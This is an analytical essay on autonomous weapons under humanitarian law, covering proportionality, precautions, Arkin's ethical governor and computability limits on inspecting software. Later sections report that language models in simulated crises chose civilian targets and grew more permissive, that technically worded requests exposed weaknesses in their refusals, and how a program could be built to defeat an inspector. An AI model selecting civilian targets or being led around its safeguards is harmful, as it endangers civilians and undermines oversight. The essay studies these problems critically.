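Some critics object to delegating these judgements to a machine, however capable it is. The ICRC argues that the duties fall on human beings, because the treaty addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) holds that weighing civilian casualties against military advantage is a moral judgement as well as a legal one, so humans must endorse it.

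### Deciding before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that the weapons may be lawful even if a machine cannot judge proportionality, because a person can make that judgment before launch and leave the machine to enforce limits on place, time, type of target and tolerated harm. Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015) takes roughly this position in a reply to the lawyer Sebastian Wuschka. It agrees with him that armies cannot at present delegate the proportionality analysis to a machine, but disputes his conclusion that using the weapons must therefore violate the proportionality rule.

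Schmitt and Thurnher describe a system in which a person could decide the maximum civilian harm that would generally be acceptable for destroying a type of target, and programmers could enter that limit into the weapon. They suggest that "valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would generally be reasonable" in intense fighting. If the fighting is not intense enough to justify any civilian death for a tank, the commander would not use a weapon with that fixed limit. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has also proposed treating civilian harm numerically.

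A fixed limit will sometimes be wrong. A limit of one civilian casualty may be too strict if the target is a tank shelling a crowded town, and too lenient if a ceasefire starts in an hour. An overly strict limit deprives the attacker of an opportunity but does not make the attack unlawful, so a cautious commander can set it very low. Even a limit of zero does not protect people beside the target if the weapon's sensors fail to detect them.

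Schmitt and Thurnher also consider limits that an operator could change by radio during the mission, and software that would raise the limit by itself when it found a concentration of tanks. Such software would estimate military advantage, although by rules that people wrote. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon make robust assessments of advantage, and they expect people to keep making the actual decision when launching, programming or redirecting the weapon.

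The ICRC sets a stricter test for judgements made in advance. The user must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person has to act. It cites as a precedent the CCW's rules on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

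Sari argues that a commander cannot complete the required legal assessments when activating the weapon. He divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and identifying the individual person or object. The duty concerns the particular person or object the weapon will hit, so it continues until someone or something has identified that target. He also argues that verification must come before the proportionality assessment, because the proportionality rule concerns attacks directed at military objectives. If he is right, a commander who launches a weapon against a category of targets has completed neither verification nor the proportionality assessment.

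The disagreement makes little practical difference in some places. If the only objects that could trigger a strike are enemy warships on an otherwise empty sea, judging them as a class is nearly as good as judging each ship. But beside a public road, much can change between judging a class of targets and striking one of them.

### Choosing another weapon

Precautions are a separate duty from proportionality. The *Tallinn Manual* notes that an attacker must take steps to minimise civilian harm even when the expected harm is not excessive. In the example of the clearing, 0.4 expected casualties might well be proportionate for a working radar. But if the attacker can approach from the other side without any disadvantage, he must do so, because that halves the expected harm.

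The duty to take precautions covers only those that are feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC's casebook lists factors that affect feasibility, such as the accuracy of the available weapons, how close civilians are, the protection of the attacker's own forces, and the need to save some weapons for more important targets.

Schmitt and Thurnher conclude from the duty to choose the least harmful means that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled weapon would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. The ICRC takes a similar view. It says the duty may require a different weapon when the autonomous weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, or when its use makes it impossible to give civilians effective warning.

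Legal experts disagree about whether the duty to take precautions is enough. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that it should largely ease the concerns of those who want a ban, and that a ban could even harm civilians by removing a weapon with better sensors than the alternatives. Sassòli similarly observes that a robot has no survival instinct and can wait until the last moment before using force. The ICRC wants a treaty with specific limits because states disagree about what the existing rules require. The duty may also be insufficient because it requires comparing an autonomous weapon only with feasible alternatives, and there may be none where jamming has grounded remotely piloted drones.

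### A bus beside the radar

Suppose an air force is about to fly through the valley. The radar moves between three clearings along the road and transmits only in short bursts, so the commander releases a munition that can search for two hours and strike the radar when it next transmits. The staff have estimated the casualties for a strike at each clearing, and the highest estimate is the 0.2 worked out earlier. After 40 minutes, a bus carrying 30 civilians stops ten metres from the radar. If each passenger has a 60% chance of death or serious injury, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 18.2.

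The radar is still a military objective, so striking it would not mean mistaking a civilian object for a military one. But the commander approved the attack on an estimate of 0.2, and 18.2 may well be excessive. At launch, he knew when the raid was due, what that morning's photographs of the clearings showed and how much traffic the road usually carried. He can learn about the bus only if something is watching the clearing and sending him what it records.

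A seeker that detects only radar emissions cannot detect the bus. A camera or heat sensor could detect a large object that was not in the morning's photographs. None of these sensors can detect whether the raid is still going ahead, so none can measure the military value of destroying the radar.

If the operator has a camera and a working radio link, he can meet the duty to cancel or suspend the attack. He may not have to give up the radar as a target, because the bus may drive away in the remaining 80 minutes.

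If jamming has cut the link but the camera still works, software could apply a rule chosen before launch, such as holding fire while any unexpected vehicle is within 50 metres. The people who chose the rule would have taken a precaution, and the machine would carry it out. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the people who program and launch the weapon remain responsible for compliance, which supports relying on such a rule if it is reasonable for the setting. The ICRC maintains that a technical feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. It says the design should let a person monitor the situation and intervene in time, and that a weapon that does not allow this needs an effective means of destroying or neutralising itself, with a backup that deactivates it.

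If a weapon has neither a camera nor a link, nobody can fulfil the duty to stop an attack that would cause excessive harm. This does not mean that anyone has violated the duty, because Article 57 requires an attacker to stop if it "becomes apparent" that the harm would be excessive, and nobody is able to see that. On that reading alone, an attacker could avoid the duty by choosing such a weapon.

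The duty to choose the least harmful means closes much of this loophole, because it applies before launch. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a feasible precaution that another weapon would have allowed. A lawyer reviewing the strike would therefore ask whether the commander could have foreseen, perhaps from a bus timetable, that a bus might stop on that road within two hours, and whether he could have used a munition with a camera.

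A cruise missile may fly for an hour, so a bus may arrive after its launch too. But the missile's planner knows where and at what minute it will hit, and can check whether a bus is due there then. The munition's planner has to consider three clearings over 120 minutes.

Lawyers may still disagree about whether 18 casualties are excessive for this radar, especially if it is guiding a missile at an aircraft when the bus arrives. Governments can practise on such cases with the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Its scenarios cover land, sea and air operations, in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. UNIDIR first announced the compendium as a field manual, but it contains no legal conclusions and leaves states to apply their own doctrine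 and reading of the law. Earlier UNIDIR research found that many disputes about these weapons come from long-standing differences over humanitarian law, which the weapons amplify. UNODA's programme for the experts' last session listed four workshops where delegates could work through some of the scenarios.

### How long a judgement lasts

The two-hour window was the commander's choice, and how much risk it carries depends on the traffic. Suppose vehicles stop beside the radar at random, on average λ times an hour. If the commander last saw the clearing empty t hours ago, the chance that at least one vehicle has stopped there since is

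1 − e^(−λt).

If he is willing to accept a chance r that this has happened, the longest window he can allow is

t = −ln(1 − r) / λ.

The window is therefore inversely proportional to the traffic. Humanitarian law does not specify a value for r, and the 5% in the table is an illustration.

| Average time between vehicles stopping | Chance that one stops within two hours | Longest window at a 5% risk |
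|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 5% | About 2 hours |
| 8 hours | 22% | 25 minutes |
| 2 hours | 63% | 6 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 98% | 1.5 minutes |

A two-hour window is suitable only for the quietest of these roads. The figures somewhat overstate the danger at the moment of the strike, because some vehicles will have left by then. But a larger search area increases the danger. If the munition could strike at any of ten clearings, each with one vehicle stopping every 40 hours, then a vehicle stops at one of them every four hours on average. To keep the chance of this below 5%, the window would have to be about 12 minutes. The ICRC likewise says that the likelihood and scale of changes grow with the area, the duration and the dynamic nature of the situation.

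Averaging can hide this risk. If there is a 5% chance that the bus will be there during the strike, its 18 passengers add only 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 to the expected casualties. A commander might accept that for an important radar, even though he would never approve a strike with the bus in view. Under the ICRC's test, he cannot average in this way, because each possible strike has to be lawful. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every use on land, since there is always some chance that a bus will be there. The ICRC avoids that result by counting only reasonably foreseeable changes, but it does not say how likely a change must be to count.

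A commander can keep a munition in the air for longer if somebody checks the scene, because t in the formula is the time since the last look, not since launch. On the road where a vehicle stops every two hours, an operator who looks every five minutes keeps the risk at each strike below 5%, even if the munition circles all afternoon. If the link fails, the operator can no longer check and t keeps growing. For such cases, the US directive on autonomous weapons, in the 2012 version that Schmitt and Thurnher cite, requires measures to ensure that a weapon that cannot complete its engagements in the intended time ends them or seeks further input from an operator.

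The formula also depends on traffic staying the same. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to humanitarian law, warns that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of harm and must take account of changes on the ground. The attacker may cause some of those changes. If the air raid begins while the munition is still circling, families may leave the villages by the only road through the valley, and a traffic count from that morning will be a poor guide to how many of them are near the radar.

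## Programming the rules of war into the weapon

A commander who sends a munition after a moving radar has to anticipate what might drive up beside it. In 2006, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin began work on a weapon programmed with the rules of war, which would not fire when those rules prohibited the shot. He set out the design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and in 2008 he summarized his hypothesis for The New York Times: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can".

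The design could be useful even if the hypothesis is false, since a weapon that blocks some unlawful shots is better than the same weapon without that ability. But the work is famous for its hypothesis, which is based on a low opinion of soldiers.

### How soldiers behave

A soldier at a checkpoint may not know whether an approaching car holds a family or a bomb. If he waits to find out, he may die, so he may shoot too early. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that a robot can wait because its owners can accept losing it. Even a machine that isn't clever would have this advantage if it were expendable, and this is probably his best argument. But it depends on the owners' choices, and Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, concede that nothing guarantees armies will design robots to put civilian lives above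 their own survival.

Arkin adds that designers can leave out fear and anger, that machines can combine more sensor data than a person can, and that a robot working beside soldiers could report their abuses. He also thinks machines can avoid "scenario fulfillment", which means bending new information to fit what one already expects. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, points instead to the ships' software. He says it had reused a tracking label that had belonged, within the previous hour, to a fighter coming in to land, so the climbing airliner looked like a descending fighter. Both explanations could be true, but Fleischman's weakens the case for handing the decision to software.

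For evidence about soldiers, Arkin relies on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, which the Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV carried out in 2006. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or get important information, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. On some questions the two services differed:

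| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

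Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, which fits Arkin's point about emotion. But most of these figures record attitudes, the one about conduct covers broken property as well as assault, and none of them measures how machines behave. The survey also suggests that clearer instruction from leaders would be a simpler remedy, because over a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the marines did not agree that their leaders had made it clear they must not mistreat noncombatants.

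Some of the causes of atrocity that Arkin lists, such as unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, come from commanders. A robot without anger would still act on them if a commander wrote them into its instructions. Emotions also restrain people. Arkin cites the wartime interviewer S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that only 15% of the men in one group had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since disputed Marshall's figures, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, a robot without emotions would lack that reluctance.

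### How the governor decides

The main component of Arkin's design is the ethical governor, which sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapons that would carry it out. He named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the set of all the robot's possible responses, some of which are lethal, and only some of the lethal ones are ethically permissible. If the robot proposes an impermissible lethal response, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with no action, and tells the operator which rule applied.

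The rules come in two kinds. Prohibitions derive from humanitarian law and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may shoot. Obligations derive from the rules of engagement alone, and identify what the mission requires the robot to attack. If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, the robot may fire only if

not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ), and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ).

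The robot can therefore fire only if at least one obligation is true and no prohibition is, so a robot with no obligations in its memory would never fire. Requiring an obligation is stricter than humanitarian law, which permits attacks on military objectives without requiring them. Arkin and his team wanted this extra condition so that every lethal act could be traced to an instruction that one person had written and another had accepted.

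The governor applies the rules in a fixed order:

1. It confirms that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that there is a military need, and that a person has assumed responsibility.
2. It checks whether the robot's certainty about the target exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission. If not, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
3. It tests the prohibitions.
4. It tests the obligations.
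5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that will destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians.

In the prototype, the last step begins with the most effective weapon. The software goes through the release points from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would violate a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage from a release at each remaining point. It keeps the point with the lowest total. If that total is too high, it tries the next most effective weapon, and if no weapon qualifies, it does not fire. The acceptable total depends on a five-level scale of military necessity. The lowest level allows no collateral damage, the second allows low damage, the third and fourth allow medium damage, and the fifth allows high damage.

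This search minimises harm for each weapon in turn, but it stops at the first weapon that passes. Suppose a bomb is slightly more likely than a missile to destroy a truck, but the bomb would kill one bystander and the missile would kill nobody. If the scale allows one death, the search selects the bomb and never considers the missile. The duty of precautions would normally require the missile. A programmer who noticed the problem could easily correct it by making the search compare all the weapons before choosing.

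### A convoy beside a hospital

Arkin's team ran the governor in a simulator called MissionLab. In one scenario, a drone with guided bombs and Hellfire missiles finds an enemy convoy inside an area where its orders allow attacks. A hospital is to the west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The team had set the drone's ordinary control software to propose an attack on any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

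The convoy counts as identified, no prohibition applies to it, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does apply, so the governor moves on to the search. It starts with a 500-pound bomb, which the team had given a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for a Hellfire. At some release points, the blast would damage the hospital, which a prohibition rules out. At others, it would damage the apartment building, which is more harm than this low-priority target justifies. The software then finds a point that spares both buildings, although people in the taxi may die. The scale allows low collateral damage at this level of necessity, so the drone receives permission to drop the bomb.

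Another scenario ends sooner. The drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because of this rule:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both conditions are true, so the prohibition applies. The rule simplifies humanitarian law, which protects cultural property from attack but does not make fighters immune just because they are near it. A programmer had to set the distance within which the rule forbids an attack. The team based the scene loosely on a 2006 event in which American forces, without a governor, declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

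*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reported to the US Army Research Office that the project had met all its goals. This was fair, because the goal was a working prototype. The demonstrations showed that the logic gives the intended answer when its inputs are correct. The simulator held correct information about which vehicles were hostile and which building was the hospital. The weapon statistics and the scale of tolerable harm were hypothetical. No enemy tried to deceive the drone, and no soldiers faced the same scenes for comparison, so the demonstrations did not test the claim that robots could outperform soldiers.

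### Restricting weapons after a mistake

Because the governor may let a bad shot through, the team added an "ethical adaptor" that takes weapons away from a robot whose attacks do more harm than it predicted. It keeps a running score called guilt. Arkin and his co-authors say plainly that the robot feels nothing and that the word refers only to a number. After each attack, the score rises by

guilt = a × (β − θ),

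where β is a weighted sum of the harm done, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and a is smaller for more important missions. In the demonstration, each civilian casualty had a weight of 1, civilian casualties beyond what the target justified had a weight of 50 for each step of misestimation, and excess damage to buildings had a weight of 25. Any casualty on the robot's own side meant maximum guilt.

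A simulated helicopter bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian harm. Two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. With a at 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, and θ left out, the calculation is

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

That exceeds the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again causes unexpected civilian deaths. Its score reaches the maximum of 100, and it loses the use of every weapon until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission.

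Almost all of the 57.75 points come from the wrong prediction. If the civilian deaths had stayed within what the target was supposed to justify, each would have added only 0.75 points, and the helicopter would have been disarmed only after 134 deaths. The team calls the weights arbitrary placeholders, so that figure should not be read as a proposal. Still, the formula penalises a wrong prediction far more than the deaths themselves. This has a legal basis, since proportionality depends on expected harm, but it means the adaptor offers little protection if the scale allows too much civilian harm from the start.

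The adaptor also doesn't identify the cause of an error. If the helicopter failed to detect the civilians because its map was old, it will still be using that map when it fires the missiles. A smaller warhead limits the damage from the next error but doesn't make that error less likely.

### Signing for the mission

A third component, the responsibility advisor, checks the identity and training date of the operator launching the robot. It then displays the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. To launch the robot, the operator accepts responsibility by typing his name.

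The advisor also handles overrides. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing. Two authorised people must send separate messages to unlock a shot that the governor has forbidden, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system can err only by holding fire.

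In their design, an override reverses whatever answer the governor gives, which is dangerous if taken literally. Suppose an operator overrides a "yes" to stop an attack, and a second later the governor detects an ambulance and changes its answer to "no". The override, if still in place, would turn that "no" into permission to fire. A version for real use would have to tie each override to the specific answer the operator meant to reverse.

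In a modest test of the advisor, an experimenter played a new user, and the software displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The team left it to later experiments to show whether real operators would read such screens carefully or behave better afterwards.

### Correct rules, wrong facts

The governor examines only statements about the battlefield, such as "target is an enemy convoy", which come from sensors, databases and people. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, illustrates the weakness of relying on such statements with a robot that has a flawless ethical reasoner and a single rule, which forbids it to knock down any tower of soda cans that its operator doesn't own. When the operator orders it to knock down somebody else's red tower, it refuses. When he then tells it to drive straight ahead, it knocks the tower down, because nobody has taught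 it that driving ahead would do that.

Once the designers have fixed this, the operator says the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. When that stops working, he says the owner gave him the tower. The designers could make the robot distrust anyone who has given it a forbidden order, but then it would be useless to an honest person who mixed up two towers. A military operator could deceive a governor in much the same way, by recording that a hospital has closed or drawing the permitted area around a village.

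Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their work assumes accurate identification of targets, which was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", and predict that machines will eventually surpass people at it. Until then, the certainty threshold helps only if the certainty figures match how often the system is right. A classifier that is less accurate in new surroundings may still produce the same confidence figures.

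In *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the lawyer Noto La Diega (2018) argues that applying distinction and proportionality in a real war is quite different from translating them into code from hypothetical scenarios, and that interpretation requires sympathy and empathy. Arkin, by contrast, thinks the law of war is unusually suitable for coding. He told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

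Each of them is right about part of the law. A ban on bombing hospitals converts fairly well into a rule, provided the machine has accurate information about where the hospitals are and whether the enemy is using them. The ban on "excessive" civilian harm does not convert well. The prototype uses a five-level scale to determine what is excessive, but a person must first assign the convoy a level, and that choice involves most of the judgement the law requires.

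Rules can also conflict. The governor avoids deadlock by giving every prohibition priority over every obligation, so an order to attack convoys never outweighs the protection of a hospital. This works because the design treats holding fire as always permissible, and it usually is. But if gunmen are shooting villagers from beside a shrine, a robot with the cemetery rule will not fire on them. A human commander might decide that the villagers matter more than the shrine, but the governor has no rule for weighing one against the other. An exception for massacres would help in that case, though the robot would then need to recognise a massacre.

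Fleischman goes further, citing a paper in which Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that a formal system covering every aspect of moral reasoning would need a complete description of all the relevant rules and facts. Since combat is fluid, Fleischman infers that Arkin's goal is impossible. That inference is hasty, because Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also allow that programmers may be able to formalise important parts of ethics for a specific context. Arkin aims at something he calls bounded morality, a limited set of rules for a limited mission. The harder question for Arkin is whether a battlefield stays within those limits throughout a mission.

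### Research or advertisement

Both critics also question the purpose of the work. Noto La Diega calls artificial conscience a marketing ruse that makes lethal robots acceptable to society, and Fleischman suspects that it soothes the consciences of the people who build them. Arkin (2014) openly lists past funding from the US Army, the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*.

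Whether a governor would work does not depend on the motives behind it. A more serious version of the complaint is that armies could use the promise of ethical robots to defend weapons that have no governor. Communications of the ACM reported that Arkin received a three-year, $300,000 grant for the project and described it as a hard sell within the Army. The magazine added that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system. The grant was very small for military research. This evidence suggests that the Army was less interested in the idea than the charge of marketing implies, and that no one can assume the next weapon will have a governor.

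Arkin has been more cautious in replying to his critics than in stating his hypothesis. He calls his results very preliminary, lists reliable identification of combatants among the "daunting problems remaining", and says it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. He has also called for a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they meet his standard of doing at least as well as human soldiers in comparable circumstances. Unlike supporters of a permanent ban, he would lift the restriction once the weapons met that standard.

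The moratorium answers much of the marketing charge, because someone trying to sell robots would be unlikely to ask customers to wait. But somebody would have to decide which soldiers to compare the robots with. A robot might do better than frightened recruits at a checkpoint but worse than a trained crew with a lawyer beside them. People may also want robots to do better than soldiers. In a survey by Arkin's own project, 66% of respondents favoured higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, even though the typical respondent was a young American or western European man who liked robots.

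### From coded rules to trained models

Arkin's team kept neural networks out of the ethical components. Engineers can read and correct a coded rule, whereas a network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand. Since then, machine learning has taken over much of target recognition and is spreading into the software that chooses what a machine does next.

One common method, reinforcement learning, trains a controller by giving it points for good results and deducting them for bad ones, so a prohibition becomes a deduction. Suppose the designers award 10 points for destroying a tank and deduct 100 for killing a civilian. If a shot is sure to destroy the tank and has a 5% chance of killing one civilian, its expected score is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the controller learns to fire. A larger penalty makes it more cautious, but a sufficiently valuable target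 can outweigh any finite penalty. In Arkin's governor, a prohibition applies however valuable the target is.

The two approaches can be combined because the governor is a separate component. Engineers could place it after a trained controller to block forbidden actions. This arrangement, which machine learning researchers call shielding, would still depend on correct labels.

Language models offer another way around the coding problem because they can take the law of war in ordinary prose, but applying the law is harder than knowing it. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, gave eight leading models requests that plainly violated humanitarian law. Most of the models refused most of the time, and a standard safety instruction improved their explanations, but requests in technical language or for computer code exposed weaknesses. Refusing to help with an obvious crime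 also takes much less judgment than assessing a strike on a bridge that both soldiers and civilians use.

Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) came closer to real targeting by having three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, choose targets over several turns in 90 simulated crises. All three selected civilian objects. Llama did so about three and a half times per simulation on average, and Gemini slightly less than once. The models also tolerated more civilian casualties in later turns than in earlier ones.

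These were general-purpose models without special training for the task, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores are little evidence of what a purpose-built system could do in late 2026. Drinkall compared the models with one another, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better in the same simulations. The rise in tolerated casualties is still a problem for Arkin's argument. He expected machines to be steadier than soldiers because they have no fear or desire for revenge, but these models, which have neither, became more permissive as the crisis went on.

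## What computability theory proves about moral machines

Better models may choose targets more carefully than the three in those simulations. But in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that even the best software would make some mistakes, because there are moral choices that no computer program can always get right. They were answering claims much like Arkin's. Their argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do.

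The paper's central theorem is correct, but it concerns one rather special task, inspecting somebody else's software, and proves less about weapons than the conclusions suggest.

### Four trolleys

The paper builds up to its theorem through four versions of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics about a runaway trolley and a switch that can divert it. In the first, the trolley is heading for a group of children, and men working on the only other track would be severely injured if it were diverted. Somebody gets hurt either way, so neither option is right, although one may be less bad.

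In the second case, the trolley is heading for an abandoned track, where it will slow down harmlessly. A notorious villainess stands at the switch, apparently about to send it towards the workers, and a distant bystander can stop her only by shooting her. At that moment she is deciding to give up evil. The bystander should not shoot, but cannot know this, because the future depends on a choice she has not finished making.

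In the third case, she really is pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted and will not move. Shooting her would again achieve nothing, but this time the bystander just doesn't know that the switch is stuck.

People do no better than machines in these three cases. A drone operator watching a man dig beside a road is in much the same position as the bystander. So Englert and colleagues wanted a fourth case in which one option is clearly right, all the information is available and chance plays no part, yet a computer cannot reliably find the right option.

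In this case, the railway replaces the rusty switch with an automatic one, and the engineer who wrote its software is the villainess, who says she has reformed. She hands over the complete source code. The software may be safe, or it may contain an instruction that, on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals, sends a train onto a closed track where people are working. A robot is holding her. If the software is safe on every possible input, the robot must release her and let her install it. If any input would make it send a train at the workers, the robot must keep her in custody. The robot has unlimited time to decide. In a harder version, she also promises, truthfully, that her software always runs quickly.

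Hidden instructions of this kind do exist. The paper's examples are the Michelangelo virus, which took effect only on a particular date, and surveillance software made for the German authorities, some versions of which contained code that would have violated the constitution if activated. A defence ministry that buys most of its components from one foreign company might reasonably want to check them all for sabotage.

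### The halting problem

The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case.

Running a program and waiting cannot always settle whether it will stop, because a program that has run for a year might stop tomorrow or never. For example, a short program could try every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, and stop if it finds one for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This program never stops, but mathematicians could not be sure of that until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994.

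Turing's result is stronger than the observation that some cases are hard. The proof starts by supposing that there is a program H that always correctly determines whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, C, which takes the text of any program as its input and does the following:

1. It runs H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
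2. If H outputs "yes", C enters an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "no", C halts.

C can take its own text as input. If C then halts, H must have output "yes", because H is always right, but a "yes" makes C loop forever. If C loops forever, H must have output "no", but a "no" makes C halt. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

A yes-or-no question that covers infinitely many cases is called undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The halting problem is undecidable, so any program that attempts it will sometimes wrongly predict that a program halts, wrongly predict that it never halts, or fail to give an answer. A faster computer does not help. Englert and colleagues point out that every known digital computer, including a quantum computer, can solve only the problems that Turing's simple model of a computer can solve, though it may solve them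 faster.

### From halting to hidden instructions

The software in a railway switch is supposed to run for years without halting, so the robot must instead determine whether any input makes the software execute the instruction that sends a train at the workers. Proposition 10 in the paper establishes that this question is also undecidable, even if the software is guaranteed to run in linear time. This means that it finishes within c·n + c steps on any input of n bits, where c is a fixed number, so doubling the length of a long input roughly doubles the number of steps allowed.

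The proof turns every halting question into a question about hidden instructions. Take any program B and any input y. Then write a program A that works like this:

1. A has y stored inside it and accepts any string of bits as its own input. Call the length of that string n.
2. A simulates the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B halts within those n steps, A jumps to line i.
4. If B has not halted by then, A stops somewhere else.

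If B halts on y after 5,000 steps, every input of 5,000 bits or more takes A to line i. If B never halts on y, no input takes A there. Line i is therefore reachable exactly when B halts on y. An inspector that could always tell whether line i was reachable would solve the halting problem, since anyone could turn B into A and run the inspector on A. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so no such inspector exists.

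Suppose the engineer's software runs n steps of the Fermat search whenever it receives an n-bit signal, and sends the train at the workers if the search finds a solution within those steps. The software is harmless, but a robot can be certain of that only if it can prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The engineer could just as well have used an unsolved problem.

Her promise of speed doesn't help because it limits only how long each run takes. The robot can watch any run of A to the end and soon find out what A does with that input. But there are infinitely many inputs to try, and the trigger may need a longer one than any tried so far. Proposition 10 sets no limit on the length of the dangerous input, just as the halting problem sets no limit on how long a program may run before it stops.

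### Drones that inspect cars

One military example is set in a near future in which cars drive themselves in convoys linked by radio. Extremists tamper with the control software, and whole convoys crash, killing hundreds of people. The army wants autonomous drones that land on suspicious vehicles and read the autopilot's program. If the program is malicious, the drone must stop the convoy with deadly force; otherwise, it must leave the convoy alone. By Proposition 10, any such drone will fail to make the right choice in at least some cases.

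It matters which way the drone fails. It could try one input after another and attack only when it found one that triggered the malicious instruction. It would then never attack a convoy whose software was harmless, and because every run is short, it would eventually find the trigger in any malicious program. For some harmless convoys, it would never stop searching. With a time limit, it would also miss some malicious convoys, and people would die in the resulting crashes.

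The robot at the railway has the opposite default. It releases the engineer only after establishing that her software is safe, so it may hold an innocent woman forever. Because of undecidability, a machine will sometimes lack an answer, but its designer can still choose to have it hold fire in those cases, as Arkin did with the ethical governor.

### A different program for each inspector

The technology site Motherboard reported that the paper showed the halting problem will prevent artificial intelligence from correctly determining whether to kill. The theorem establishes much less than that. It shows that no single inspector can correctly judge every program, which does not rule out an inspector that correctly judges a particular program.

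For every inspector, there is some program that defeats it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. The program contains a copy of the inspector and runs it on the program's own text. It then misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if the verdict is "unsafe". An enemy who captured one of the inspecting drones and copied its software could try to write such a program.

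But no single program defeats every inspector. Any given autopilot either has a hidden trigger or doesn't, so an inspector that always outputs "malicious" or one that always outputs "harmless" will classify it correctly. These inspectors are useless, but they show that every autopilot can be classified correctly by some inspector. The same applies to any finite list. If the roads contain 40 versions of the autopilot, some table of 40 answers is entirely correct, and a drone could carry that table. Filling it in might take years of work, but no theorem of computability rules out any entry.

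Englert and colleagues concede that the cases in which an inspector fails might be rare and artificial. They add that it is surprisingly hard even to define "most" programs when there are infinitely many, because the proportion depends on how one encodes them. Undecidability therefore provides no error rate. It would hold whether an inspector misjudged half of all the cars it met or none in a century of use, and only testing could show which.

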